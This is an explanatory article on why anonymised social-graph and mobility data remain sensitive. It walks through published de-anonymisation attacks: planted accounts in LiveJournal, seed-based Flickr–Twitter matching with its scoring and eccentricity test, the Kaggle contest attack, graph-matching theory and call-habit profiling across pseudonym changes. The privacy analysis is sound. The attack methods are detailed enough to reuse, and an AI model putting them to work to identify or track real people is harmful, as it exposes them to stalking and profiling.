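# Privacy of social-network and mobility data: why graph data is sensitive

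## What are social graphs and mobility traces, and what can they reveal?

A social graph is a record of how people are connected, such as who calls, messages, follows or befriends whom. A mobility trace is a time-ordered list of the places where a phone network, an app or a sensor recorded one person or device. Companies routinely collect both when they run phone services, apps and advertising, and they often remove names before sharing or selling the data. Removing names protects people much less than it seems to, because the pattern of someone's ties or movements can be as distinctive as a name. These patterns can also reveal facts about people who never disclosed anything.

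### A call graph and a week of locations

In mathematics, a graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. A node's degree is its number of links. For example, a graph could show which of six customers of one phone company talk with each other over a month. Ana talks with Ben, Chloe and Dev. Ben and Chloe also talk with each other, Dev talks with Ema, and Ema talks with Farid. This graph has six nodes and six edges. Ana has degree three, Farid has degree one and the other four have degree two.

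Ana, Ben and Chloe form a triangle, and triangles matter because friends of friends tend to meet. The usual measure is the clustering coefficient, which *The anonymization problem in social networks* (2024) defines as the number of triangles around a node divided by the number that could exist. Ana's three contacts make three possible pairs, and only Ben and Chloe talk to each other, so Ana's coefficient is one third. Real graphs usually have labels too. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) models them as attributes of nodes, such as a telephone number, and of edges, such as the type of relationship. A run of late calls may suggest a romance, though a single call may mean little.

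Now take Ana's week, as the phone company might store it from the cell towers her phone used.

| When | Tower | What an observer would guess |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | 12 | Home |
| Weekdays 9:00 to 17:00, except Thursday afternoon | 40 | Workplace |
| Tuesday 18:30 to 20:00 | 7 | A class, or a support group in a church hall |
| Thursday 14:10 to 15:00 | 23 | An appointment at the hospital |
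| Sunday 10:00 to 11:30 | 31 | A religious service |

These guesses require no special skill. Facebook made the first one at scale. According to *Domestic and international mobility trends in the United Kingdom*, an analysis of movement during the COVID-19 pandemic, the company treated the district where it consistently observed a user overnight as that user's home. Entries like the hospital visit have commercial value. In *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, Scaturro and Zenda (2026) describe Chris McQueen, a leukemia patient in San Diego whose phone showed advertisements for juice cleanses and unproven cancer clinics during visits to the oncologist. McQueen and other patients blame data brokers, companies that buy, combine and resell personal data.

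A mobility trace is also relational data. It links a person to places and, through shared places and times, links people to each other. If Dev's phone also uses tower 7 every Tuesday evening, an analyst can draw an edge between Ana and Dev without seeing any calls. *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility* builds such a graph from users of Foursquare, an app for registering visits to places, in New York and Tokyo. Two users are linked if they register within a set distance of each other, at most 200 metres, in the same hour. According to the paper, linked users may be strangers in the same museum. Chance is a less likely explanation when encounters repeat, though. *Group Colocation Behavior in Technological Social Networks* cites a study of the photo-sharing site Flickr by Crandall and colleagues, which found that even a few shared places and times strongly predict a social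 tie.

Some records are both social-graph and mobility data. *Evidence That Calls-Based and Mobility Networks Are Isomorphic* uses Colombian call data that lists, for each call, codes for the caller and the person called, the time to the second, and the caller's cell tower. These records form a call graph when grouped by pairs of codes, and mobility traces when grouped by caller and sorted by time.

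### Who holds the data, and what for

Phone carriers hold the most complete records. AT&T (2024) disclosed in July that someone had downloaded records of the calls and texts of nearly all its cellular customers over six months of 2022. Some of the records included cell site identifiers. The files listed which numbers had been in contact but contained no names, though AT&T noted that public online tools can often find the name linked to a number.

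Apps and advertising exchanges are a second source of location data. When an app has space for an advertisement, an automated auction sends every potential bidder a "bid request", which contains the phone's advertising identifier and, if location sharing is on, its precise position. According to the *Mobilewalla Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, the data broker Mobilewalla kept the data in bid requests even when it lost the auction, and estimated that about 60% of its consumer data came from the exchanges between January 2018 and June 2020. The FTC said this gave the company more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations. Other firms pay app developers to include their code. One British start-up, Tamoco, reported deals covering 1,000 Android apps and 100 million devices, according to Houssiau, Sapieżyński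 and colleagues (2023), in *Detrimental network effects in privacy*.

Researchers receive such data because it measures things that surveys measure badly. Epidemiologists want to know who meets whom and how far people travel during an outbreak. One American survey of adolescent health mapped the sexual relationships of almost 1,000 students at one high school. Transport planners need to know which journeys people make. Social platforms use existing ties to recommend new contacts and choose advertisements. Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2009 survey of data sharing listed published research on the call graphs of as many as 7 million customers.

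### Codes instead of names

Before sharing such files, the holder usually pseudonymises them by replacing each name or number with a code and keeping each person's records together under that code. For data to be anonymous, nobody should be able to restore the link between a record and a person (the law has its own tests for this). The two terms are easily confused. The Colombian study states that the operators' encryption makes it "impossible to identify any individual", but a few lines later gives potentially identifiable individuals as a reason for not sharing the raw data.

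Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007) argue in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?* that replacing names with random codes may not protect the people in a social graph, because readers have auxiliary information, meaning knowledge from elsewhere that they can match against the data. It may be a second social network with some of the same members, the call log of a stolen phone, or an acquaintance's memory. They contrast this with the complete social network of Mars, where it would hardly matter which Martian is which because the names mean nothing to us. Because attackers can have auxiliary information, Narayanan and Shmatikov refuse to sort attributes into identifying and harmless ones. Any attribute identifies someone if the attacker happens to know it.

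Many companies "hash" phone numbers or email addresses, which means scrambling them into codes with a fixed formula. If two companies use the same formula, one person gets the same code in both files, and the files can be joined by simply matching the codes. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, call these anonymous identifiers "oxymoronic".

### Four harms

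Suppose the phone company publishes the six-person graph with the numbers 1 to 6 in place of names.

Identity disclosure, or re-identification, means linking a pseudonymous record to the person it describes. A colleague who knows that Ana talks with three of the others can find her, since only one node has degree three. Ben is safer because a colleague who knows that he talks with two people who also talk with each other finds two matching nodes, his and Chloe's. Their positions are interchangeable, so nothing else in the graph can tell them apart. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, measure the success of re-identification by "correctness", the average chance of picking the right person from among the matching candidates. On this graph, correctness is one half for an attacker who knows only each person's degree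 and five sixths for one who knows the whole pattern of ties.

Attribute inference means deducing an undisclosed trait from other data. It often relies on homophily, the tendency of linked people to resemble each other. If Chloe is linked to Ana and Ben, who both name the same political party on their public profiles, a guess that she supports it too will be better than chance. A trait can also be inferred without identifying which node belongs to a person. Suppose a file marks the nodes of people who have called a debt-advice line, and a colleague cannot tell Ben's node from Chloe's. If both nodes carry the mark, the colleague still learns that Ben has called. Narayanan and Shmatikov use the same kind of case to show that privacy can be breached even when anonymity is preserved.

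Link inference means deducing whether two people are connected. Backstrom and colleagues set out to demonstrate this harm. Once an attacker has located Ana and Dev in the graph, they can see whether an edge connects them. Deleting sensitive edges before release only partly helps, because the remaining edges are evidence about the missing ones. That evidence can be weak, since assuming that all of Ana's contacts talk with each other would be right for one pair in three. How much a link reveals depends on the graph. In a graph of sexual relationships that records gender, one edge can reveal a person's orientation.

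Membership inference means deducing whether someone's record was in a dataset, or in the data used to train a model. If the company published only the total number of ties, six, an acquaintance who knew the five ties among the other five people could deduce that the file also includes Farid. Membership would itself be sensitive if the six people were patients of one addiction clinic, although Narayanan and Shmatikov's description of belonging to a network as "hardly sensitive" is fair for Twitter.

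*Ambiguity in Social Network Data* divides disclosures differently, into those of presence, sensitive attributes, relationships and degree, which is the number of ties a person has. It treats degree as a secret in its own right, as it plainly is in a graph of sexual partners.

### Why relational data resists anonymisation

A typical table of customers might have ten columns, and a statistician can make the ones that could identify people less precise, such as by replacing a date of birth with the year. A social graph has in effect one column for every other person in it, and a mobility trace has one for every hour. Narayanan and Shmatikov observed in 2019 that making a few attributes less precise no longer protects privacy when a dataset holds hundreds or thousands of observations about each person.

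The pattern of contacts that identifies people is also what researchers want to study, so the holder cannot simply remove it. Replacing names with codes appeals to researchers because it leaves that pattern intact. Any change large enough to hide Ana's three ties also produces wrong results about how infections or rumours spread from her.

The third difficulty is consent, because one person's record contains facts about others. If Ana gives an app access to her call log, she reveals half the edges in the six-person graph and exposes three people who did not consent. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data in this way, through an app that also collected the profiles of its users' friends. Houssiau and colleagues calculated that 270,000 installations would have exposed 68.0 million profiles, close to the 70.6 million US accounts that Facebook eventually reported,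 though they note that this is a single data point. When they applied their model to the call graph of 1.4 million phone customers, they found that an agency that took the records of a random 0.01% of phones, and of everyone those phones had contacted, would observe 18.6% of all communications on the network. Limiting the number of ties hardly helps. A cap of 500 Facebook friends would have affected 17% of users and lowered the exposed share of profiles only from 33% to about 31%.

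### How much information singles out one person

A little auxiliary information can be enough to single someone out because each bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among N therefore takes roughly log₂ N bits. That is about 33 bits for the 8.2 billion people now alive, and about 18 for the 224,000 accounts in the Twitter graph that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2009.

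A fact that is true of a share p of the population gives −log₂ p bits of identifying information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives examples based on the 2007 world population. A birthday, shared by one person in 365, gives 8.5 bits, and living in a US ZIP code with 452 residents gives 23.8. Together they give 32.3 bits, just short of the 32.6 needed to single out one person on Earth.

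Ties can supply bits just as quickly. Suppose an attacker knows that the target, one of the 224,000 accounts, follows two little-known accounts with 224 followers each. One account in 1,000 follows the first, so knowing about that tie gives the attacker ten bits. If people chose whom to follow independently, the second tie would give ten more, for a total of 20, which exceeds the 18 needed to single out the target. Knowing that the target follows a celebrity whom half the network follows gives one bit, and knowing that the target does not follow one of the little-known accounts gives almost nothing.

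But people do not choose whom to follow independently. If half the followers of the first account also follow the second, the second tie adds one bit instead of ten, and 112 candidates remain. Clustering and homophily make such overlap normal. *On the Simultaneous Preservation of Privacy and Community Structure in Anonymized Networks* (2016) reports that in a random graph, perfect re-identification against a second, correlated graph requires an average degree that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the network's size. This theoretical result calls for the same caution, because it assumes that ties form independently. Still, Romanini, Lehmann and Kivelä (2021), in *Privacy and uniqueness of neighborhoods in social networks*, found that average degree is crucial to the risk and that dense networks are more exposed.

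Facts about places overlap in the same way, because people tend to live within reach of their work. Say that 4,000 people live near Ana's home tower and 4,000 work near her office tower. Each fact alone is worth 21 bits, and together they would be worth 42, more than enough to single her out among everyone on Earth, if they were independent. But if 40 of the people who live near her home tower, Ana included, also work near her office tower, the second fact adds fewer than seven bits and leaves 40 candidates. The correct procedure, as EFF notes, is to take the probability of each new fact given those already known; a star sign, for example, adds nothing once the birthday is known. Ana's Thursday hospital visit might then be enough to identify her. In real phone records, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that the most visited place alone singled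 out almost none of the frequent callers, the top two places 17% and the top three 49%. With four known places and times, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) put the share at 93% in a dataset of 60 million people.

*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, complains that campaigners misuse the figure of 33 bits to argue that virtually all information is personally identifiable. Critics of the figure have a case on the arithmetic. Rocher and colleagues point out that the rule assumes people are spread evenly over all possible combinations of facts. With 40 bits of information on average, an attacker might correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how uneven the spread is. In *Uniquely Me!*, Hayes (2014) reports another objection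 from Barth-Jones of Columbia University, that nobody can prove a combination of traits is unique without a complete register of the population, which seldom exists.

These objections weaken the claim that people can be identified with certainty more than the claim that they are at risk. Few attackers need to search the whole world's population, since they usually know which country, city or company a file covers, and a strong probability is enough for a stalker or an advertiser. Averages can also understate the risk to some people. Rocher and colleagues note that if an attack identifies 5% of people correctly, some individuals are still identifiable, and they are likely to be those with unusual ties or journeys.

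## Can people be identified in a social graph that contains no names?

People can be identified in a graph without names if someone knows enough about their ties from another source. An attacker who adds a handful of accounts to a network before its owner releases the graph can then locate chosen people in it, and small groups of ordinary members can often locate themselves. Matching the released graph against a second network whose members are named can identify far more people. In the best-known experiment, this method correctly identified several thousand, but it made more mistakes than summaries of the result usually suggest.

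### Accounts planted before the release

Backstrom and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows that a company will soon release its graph with random codes in place of names. The attacker opens a few accounts, links them to one another in a random pattern, and links each target to a different combination of them. Sending a message may be enough to create a tie. After the company releases the graph, the attacker searches for the pattern to find the planted accounts, then identifies each target by its combination of ties to them. The attacker can then see which targets are tied to each other.

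This works only if no other group of nodes in the network has the same pattern. The pattern must also have no symmetry, or the attacker could not tell the planted accounts apart, just as nobody could tell Ben's node from Chloe's in the six-person graph. Finally, the search must be fast, although finding a particular small graph inside a huge one is generally a very hard computation.

The pattern of ties among the attacker's accounts is almost certainly unique if there are enough accounts. The attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to link each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k accounts, except for one chain of ties that is always included to make the search easier. The number of possible patterns therefore grows roughly as 2 to the power k²/2, while there are at most nᵏ ways to pick k nodes in order from a network of n people. Once k is a little more than 2 log₂ n, there are far more patterns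 than places where a copy could occur by accident, whatever the rest of the network looks like. For a network of 4.4 million people, that means about 45 accounts.

In practice, far fewer accounts were enough. Backstrom and colleagues tried the attack on the friendship graph of the blogging site LiveJournal, which had 4.4 million users and 77 million ties, after removing the user names. Seven new accounts usually sufficed. When each had 20 to 60 ties to the rest of the network, the attack located 70 targets on average, which revealed whether a tie existed in each of 2,415 pairs of people (70 × 69 / 2). With 10 to 20 outside ties per account, it located 34 targets. Many of the 2,415 pairs may have had no tie, but learning that two people are not in contact is also a disclosure.

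Seven accounts were enough, instead of 45, because the attacker also knows how many ties each account has. The pattern of ties among the seven would not have identified anyone by itself, since all 734 possible patterns of seven nodes containing such a chain already occurred somewhere in LiveJournal. Knowing each account's number of ties, or degree, also kept the search short. In the version with fewer outside ties, about 70,000 nodes had the right degree to be the first planted account, but the program abandoned nearly all of them after a step or so because the next node had the wrong degree or the wrong ties. The whole search tree typically had about 90,000 entries.

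In theory, a variant of the attack needs even fewer planted accounts. Twelve could locate three chosen people in a network of 100 million with at least 99% probability. But these accounts form a dense cluster with very few ties to anyone else, which makes them easier for the company to notice.

### Friends who look for themselves

In the passive attack, a member of the network recruits a few friends instead of creating new accounts, and together they record which of them are linked and how many contacts each has. After the graph is released, they search it for a group that matches. In LiveJournal, groups of three or four could often find themselves, and finding a group of six took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

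Once the friends have located themselves in the graph, they can identify any contact who is the only person linked to a particular subset of the group and to none of its other members. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have located themselves in a larger version of their graph, and only Dev is linked to Ana and Chloe but not to Ben. They can then identify Dev and check whether Dev has a tie to anyone else they have identified. A group of k friends has 2ᵏ − 1 such subsets, so six friends could identify at most 63 people. The real number was much smaller, because most subsets had either no contact or several. The group can identify more people, and choose whom to target, if its members add a few ties to their targets before the release.

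Backstrom and colleagues considered the passive attack striking because nobody does anything suspicious beforehand. Most members of a large network have already done the preparation it requires just by making friends.

Narayanan and Shmatikov considered the passive attack realistic but only on a small scale, since the colluding friends can expose only some of the people they already know. They were more sceptical of planted accounts, because exposing a large part of a network would take tens of thousands of them. Fake subscribers on a telephone network are expensive, and social sites use email checks and other means to verify new accounts.

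Narayanan and Shmatikov also thought that a company would notice the planted accounts. Real users have little reason to befriend an unknown account, so the planted accounts would have many outgoing ties and no incoming ones. In their copy of the LiveJournal graph, with 5.3 million nodes, they found no group of seven that contained a chain and received no ties from outside, so a planted group would have been the only one. On sites that reveal a tie only when both sides have confirmed it, the links to the targets would never appear.

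Backstrom and colleagues had argued the opposite, that seven accounts are too few to stand out and that LiveJournal has many similar dense groups. Both findings can be right, because Backstrom and colleagues looked at the graph without the direction of its ties. A careful company might release it in that form, but the company itself holds the directed version and can inspect that first. An attacker who persuaded a few real users to link back would pass the simplest check. The active attack is still a good way to locate a few dozen people, and Narayanan and Shmatikov used it for that.

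### Matching one whole network against another

In Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker has an anonymous target graph and an auxiliary graph whose members are named. Some people, and some of the ties between them, appear in both. The attack starts from seeds, a few people whom the attacker can already locate in each graph. These could be planted accounts, the attacker's own friends, or people who were paid for their data. Four people who are all friends with one another make useful seeds. On the LiveJournal graph, Narayanan and Shmatikov found that the number of contacts each of the four has, together with the number each pair shares, can identify the group, though less often when the attacker's figures are less accurate.

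From the seeds, the algorithm works outwards. Suppose that Ana uses Flickr under her own name, and that the attacker wants to find her in an anonymous Twitter graph where the algorithm has already located three of her Flickr contacts. For each unidentified Twitter node, the algorithm counts how many of the three it is linked to. Popular accounts would win this count too often, simply because they are linked to so many people, so it divides the count by the square root of the node's degree. A node with nine ties, three of them to Ana's contacts, scores 3/√9 = 1.0. A node with 36 ties, again including all three, scores 3/√36 = 0.5. Say that there are two other candidates, linked to none of the three, which score 0. (The real algorithm computes one score from incoming ties and another from outgoing ties, and adds them.)

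A high score is not enough, because several candidates may score almost equally well. The algorithm therefore measures how far the best candidate stands out from the rest, which Narayanan and Shmatikov call eccentricity:

eccentricity = (highest score − second-highest score) / standard deviation of all the scores

For scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.41, and the eccentricity is 0.5 / 0.41, or about 1.2. The attacker accepts the match only if the eccentricity exceeds a chosen threshold. If the second candidate had scored 0.9, the eccentricity would have been 0.2, and a cautious attacker would have left Ana unmatched. A higher threshold produces fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

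The algorithm then checks the match in reverse by swapping the two graphs and looking for the Flickr account that best matches the chosen Twitter node. It keeps the match only if that account is Ana's.

Each accepted match then serves as a known contact when the algorithm scores other people, so a few seeds can lead to thousands of identifications. A wrong match also counts as evidence about everyone linked to it, and errors are most common early on, when there is little other evidence. The algorithm therefore revises earlier matches as evidence accumulates.

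### What the Flickr and Twitter experiment measured

Narayanan and Shmatikov collected the Flickr graph, with 3.3 million nodes, and the Twitter graph, with 224,000, in late 2007 and early 2008. To check the algorithm's answers, they looked for accounts with the same username or name on both sites, and discarded matches that could easily be coincidences, such as two people called "joe". This left about 27,000 known matches. They estimated from a sample that well under 5% of these were wrong. They gave the algorithm 150 of the matches as seeds, drawn at random from those with at least 80 ties on Flickr, and hid the names of everyone else on Twitter. Among people with accounts on both sites, less than 15% of ties appeared in both graphs, which made the task difficult.

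The algorithm matched 30.8% of the known pairs correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unmatched. In their abstract, Narayanan and Shmatikov report re-identifying a third of users "with only a 12% error rate", and most later accounts follow this description. But that 12% is a share of all known matches, including the majority for which the algorithm gave no answer. Of the answers it did give, about 28% were wrong (12.1 out of 42.9), and this is the error rate an attacker would want to know. Narayanan and Shmatikov's remark that the algorithm is "rarely wrong" when it recognises someone is hard to reconcile with that rate.

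"A third of users" is also inexact, because the percentages weight each person by degree: someone with 100 ties counts ten times as much as someone with ten. This weighting is useful because many accounts on any site are inactive, and adding a million empty accounts to a network would lower the unweighted percentage without making anyone safer. But well-connected people are easier to match, so the share of people the algorithm identified was probably below 30.8%.

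The results cover only accounts with a known counterpart on the other network. Only 5% of the names that people gave on Flickr also occurred on Twitter, so most Flickr users had no Twitter account to find. It is unknown how often the algorithm matched these users to a stranger's account, and an attacker who did not know who belonged to both networks would make the same errors. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that people who use one distinctive name everywhere may be keen early adopters of new services and easier to match than others.

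Wrong matches could still be informative. In 41% of them, the algorithm picked someone directly linked to the right person, and in 55% it picked someone who reported the same US state or foreign country. Only 27% met neither condition. The test was also unusually favourable to privacy in one way, because the algorithm used only ties, while companies usually release at least some attributes as well.

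### How many seeds, and how much noise

To study the seeds separately, Narayanan and Shmatikov took two overlapping pieces of one real network, each with over 100,000 nodes. About 40% of the people in each piece were also in the other. They then independently deleted a random third of the ties from each piece, so that half of the ties remaining in at least one piece between shared people were in both.

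The outcome depended sharply on the number of seeds. With too few, the process died out after identifying at most a few dozen people. Once there were enough for it to spread through the graph, adding more hardly changed the share of people it identified. Nearly all of the change from frequent failure to frequent success happened between 15 and 45 seeds. Epidemics similarly either die out early or reach much of the population. An attacker can exploit this by collecting seeds one at a time until the process spreads.

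Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against reading much into the numbers 15 and 45, which depend on the graph and on who the seeds are. The theoretical figure is higher. *De-anonymizing scale-free social networks by percolation graph matching* (2014) proves that in networks where a few members have very many ties, slightly more than √n seeds are enough however the attacker chooses them, or on the order of a thousand for a million people. Fewer seeds are needed if they have many contacts, because each provides evidence about more people.

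In a related test with 50 seeds, Narayanan and Shmatikov varied the noise. The algorithm identified fewer people when the two copies had fewer ties in common, but it still identified people on a large scale. The test was meant to favour the publisher, because a company that adds fake ties has to guess which ones would look plausible, whereas every tie that appeared in only one copy here was real. The section on defences covers whether heavier noise, or k-anonymity, which makes each node resemble several others, can protect people without ruining the data.

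### A contest won by identifying the data

*Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein, 2011) describes an attack that began with no one identified, whereas the attacker in the Flickr and Twitter experiment began with 150 people already identified. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, had published a graph of 1.1 million anonymous nodes and withheld some of its ties. It then listed 8,960 pairs, half of them real ties and half fake, and asked contestants to identify the real ones. During the contest, a discussion on the forum revealed that the graph came from Flickr. Narayanan and colleagues collected their own copy of Flickr's public graph to look up which pairs were real ties.

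They found their seeds among the most popular accounts. Of the 30 nodes with the most incoming ties in the contest graph, 27 were also in the top 30 of their own copy. To match them, they compared how much the followers of each pair of popular accounts overlapped, since two accounts that share many followers in one copy should do so in the other. They matched ten accounts by eye, which was enough to start the process, and later showed that a computer search could find such seeds automatically. The algorithm produced about 120,000 matches in a few hours on an ordinary laptop. Of the matches they could later check against the organisers' records, 99.3% were correct.

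The algorithm identified both people in 64.7% of the contest's pairs, and 95.2% of these identifications were right. Narayanan and colleagues handled the rest with conventional prediction, which they could train on the answers they had already looked up. They came first among 119 teams. Given a real tie and a fake one picked at random, their entry scored the real one higher 98.1% of the time. They had told the organisers about the method during the contest and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted the method.

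The accuracy was near-perfect because the two graphs were so similar. They were copies of the same network taken about six months apart, and the sets of ties that could be compared were 95.6% similar, whereas Flickr and Twitter overlapped by less than 15%. Removing the names achieved practically nothing in the contest because an attacker could obtain almost the same graph with names on it. It also did little to keep the withheld ties secret, since the runners-up reached 96.9% on the same measure without identifying anyone.

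### When a match is possible at all

Experiments can show that a given attack works, but not that a graph is safe from every other attack. Pedarsani and Grossglauser, in *On the Privacy of Anonymized Networks* (2011), therefore asked whether a graph with few enough ties would be anonymous even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They assumed a hidden graph of true relationships among n people, in which every pair has the same chance of a tie. The attacker sees two incomplete versions of it, such as one built from phone calls and one from emails. Each version includes each true tie with probability s, independently of the other ties and of the other version.

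Any way of pairing the nodes of one version with those of the other produces some mismatches, meaning ties that exist in one version while the corresponding pair in the other has none. The correct pairing also has mismatches, since both versions are incomplete, but one would expect it to have the fewest. Pedarsani and Grossglauser proved that in large networks it almost certainly does, if the average degree in each version is greater than

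8 × (2 − s)/s² × ln n

where ln n is the natural logarithm of the number of people. An attacker who could try every pairing would then identify everyone. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, but the constants are large. For a million people and s = 0.8, the formula demands an average of about 207 contacts, while the Flickr graph had about 32.

Later work showed that much less is needed. *Improved Achievability and Converse Bounds for Erdős-Rényi Graph Matching* (2016) added conditions under which a perfect match is impossible, and *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (Wu, Xu and Yu, 2021) located the exact boundary. It depends on the average number of ties per person that appear in both versions. In a sparse graph, identifying everyone becomes possible when this average exceeds ln n. For a million people, that is about 14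 shared ties, or 17 contacts in each version if s = 0.8. Below the boundary, some people have no tie that appears in both versions, so their nodes cannot be matched from the graphs alone. With an average of ten shared ties, this would affect about 45 people in a million.

Identifying only some people takes even less overlap between the two versions of the graph. For graphs about as sparse as large social networks, Wu and colleagues proved that an attacker can correctly match a fixed share of the nodes when people have, on average, somewhat more than four ties that appear in both versions, but cannot when the average is below one. In dense graphs, the attacker instead goes abruptly from matching almost nobody to matching almost everyone as the overlap grows.

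These theorems are about random graphs, whereas real social networks have triangles, tight communities and a few extremely popular members. Pedarsani and Grossglauser conjectured that this structure makes real people easier to identify, since a random graph is as uniform as a graph can be. *Impact of Clustering on the Performance of Network De-anonymization* (2015) supports the conjecture. The study used part of the friendship graph of Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, to make two versions that each kept a tie with probability 0.8. Seed-based algorithms needed far fewer seeds than on random graphs. One of them matched more than 100,000 users from about 300 seeds, although around 17% of its matches were wrong.

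The assumption that ties go missing independently is more doubtful. Pedarsani and Grossglauser tested it on 75 weeks of internal email at their university, EPFL in Switzerland. For 93% of randomly chosen pairs of ties, they could not reject the hypothesis that the two appeared independently from week to week. This fell to 72% when the two ties had a person in common, and to 50% for chains of three. They also point out that the attack would be much harder if the two versions over-represented different groups of people. If one network mainly recorded people's colleagues and the other their relatives, the busiest parts of the two could look alike but contain different people. The model also assumes that both versions have exactly the same members, which was far from true of Flickr and Twitter.

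### What algorithms can do in practice

The theorems so far concern an attacker who can compare every possible pairing, but even 20 people have more than two billion billion pairings. Most of the recent progress has been on the separate question of whether a realistic computation can find the right one.

*Achieving Almost Exact Recovery in Almost Quadratic Time* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, July 2026) presents an algorithm that needs no seeds. It compares the surroundings of two nodes (their contacts, their contacts' contacts and so on) and calculates how much more probable the resemblance would be if the nodes belonged to the same person than if they belonged to different people. It accepts a match when three separate pairs of contacts have surroundings that look related. On random graphs of the kind that Pedarsani and Grossglauser studied, the algorithm identifies all but a vanishing share of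 people if s is above about 0.58. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of people, whereas the proven limit for the best earlier method in this setting grew faster than the ninth power.

The July algorithm could still make a small proportion of mistakes. In November, Cheng, Wang and Ying (2026) removed them in *Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* by requiring five related pairs of contacts instead of three. Two strangers can look alike in this test only if several short routes through the combined graph connect them, and such routes form loops. Three pairs imply at least one loop, which does occur near a few people in a sparse random graph, but five imply at least two loops close together, which almost certainly occur nowhere. The improved algorithm can also identify everyone once people have on average slightly more than ln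 n ties in both versions. No method could do this below that boundary, so for values of s above 0.58 and moderate numbers of contacts, any identification that is possible in principle is now also feasible to compute.

There is strong theoretical evidence, though no proof, that below 0.58 no efficient algorithm can match even a fixed share of people in sparse random graphs, including in cases where unlimited computing power would be enough.

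People can be identified even when s is below 0.58, so that value should not be treated as a safety limit. If s is 0.58, about 41% of the ties that exist in either version exist in both. The overlap between Flickr and Twitter was under 15%, and Narayanan and Shmatikov still identified several thousand people. They had seeds and the irregularities of a real network to work with, while the theoretical barrier applies to attackers who have neither. The guarantee of error-free matching does not carry over to real social networks either, because it depends on short loops being rare, and they are common where people's friends tend to know each other.

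*PLANETALIGN* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the best guide for real data. It compares 14 matching methods on 18 pairs of networks, including Foursquare with Twitter, and a phone network with an email network. Older methods, like that of Narayanan and Shmatikov, assume that matching people should have matching neighbours. Newer ones either give each node a position in an abstract space, so that similar nodes lie close together, or look for the way to move all the nodes of one graph onto those of the other with the least total effort. Yu and colleagues report that the last type, known as optimal transport, now consistently performs best.

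High scores on such benchmarks do not directly measure how many people an attacker could identify. The usual measure, Hits@K, counts a success whenever the right person is among the K best candidates, so a success at K = 10 may leave nine other candidates. Yu and colleagues also created seven of the 18 pairs artificially from a single network by deleting 15% of its ties and adding 10% false ones, which leaves the two graphs much more alike than Flickr and Twitter were. Many of the methods also start from known matches or use profile information in addition to ties, though an attacker often has such information too. Attackers sometimes also have the times of calls and messages, and can use them to identify people by their behaviour even when their codes change.

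## Does changing pseudonyms or waiting make interaction data safe?

Changing people's pseudonyms regularly and letting time pass both make people harder to identify, but neither makes the data safe. People call, message and meet others in habitual ways, and an attacker who has recorded someone's habits in one period can often recognise them in another. In the leading study, about half of 43,606 phone customers could be identified this way when the two periods were a week apart, and about a quarter when they were 20 weeks apart. These results assume the attacker can also see the calls of the target's contacts. With only the target's own calls, the shares were 15% and 6%.

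### Habits outlast codes

The attacks on LiveJournal, Flickr and Twitter were matching attacks, in which the attacker looks for a record that agrees with something they already know. Both sources must therefore contain roughly the same facts. This works well for friendships because they last, but a call happens at one time. An attacker who knows that Ana called Dev at 14:05 on 3 March can look for that call in the phone company's March file, but knowing about it doesn't help with the June file.

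Changing pseudonyms takes advantage of this weakness. If the company gives every customer a new code each month, an attacker who finds Ana in the March file cannot tell which code is hers in April. When the phone company Orange released call data to researchers for its Data for Development challenge, it changed the codes every two weeks.

*Anonymization*, a 2024 review, describes profiling attacks as building a profile of each person's behaviour that holds across time and contexts. Such an attack does not need the two sources to overlap. If Ana makes most of her calls after seven in the evening, and half of them to one person, she will probably still do so in June, even if the company has changed its codes by then.

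There is good evidence that people's communication and browsing habits last. A person's "social signature" is the way they divide their communication among their contacts, such as half to one person and a fifth to the next. Because it depends on these shares and not on names, it stays the same when every pseudonym changes. *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (Heydari, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) notes that signatures built from call data are persistent and differ between people. *Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks* reports that how people divide their emails among their contacts is stable for several years. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues re-identified 80% of people from one stretch of browsing history to the next.

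### Turning a week of calls into a profile

A lasting habit identifies someone only if few other people share it. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) studied how distinctive people's calling habits are. They imagined an attacker who has an anonymous dataset from one period and a record of the target's interactions from another. All the pseudonyms differ between the two, including those of the target's contacts. The attacker wants to find the target in the dataset and obtain all of the target's interactions from that period.

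Creţu and colleagues represent each person's week as a graph that reaches one, two or three steps from that person. In the six-person example, Ana's one-step graph contains only her calls with Ben, Chloe and Dev. The two-step graph adds all the other calls of those three, which connect Ben with Chloe and Dev with Ema. The three-step graph adds the calls between Ema and Farid.

They then describe people's behaviour during the week with 23 figures, such as the number of calls made and received, the average time between calls, and the share of calls between 7 pm and 7 am. For the larger graphs, a graph neural network combines a person's figures with those of the people around them. The result is a vector of 50 numbers that acts like a position on a map, with weeks that the network treats as similar lying close together.

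Before training, there is no reason for Ana's weeks to lie closer to each other than to Ben's. Creţu and colleagues therefore train the network on triplets, each made up of two weeks from one person and one week from somebody else. For each triplet they calculate the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, distance to the same person's other week − distance to the other person's week + 0.25)

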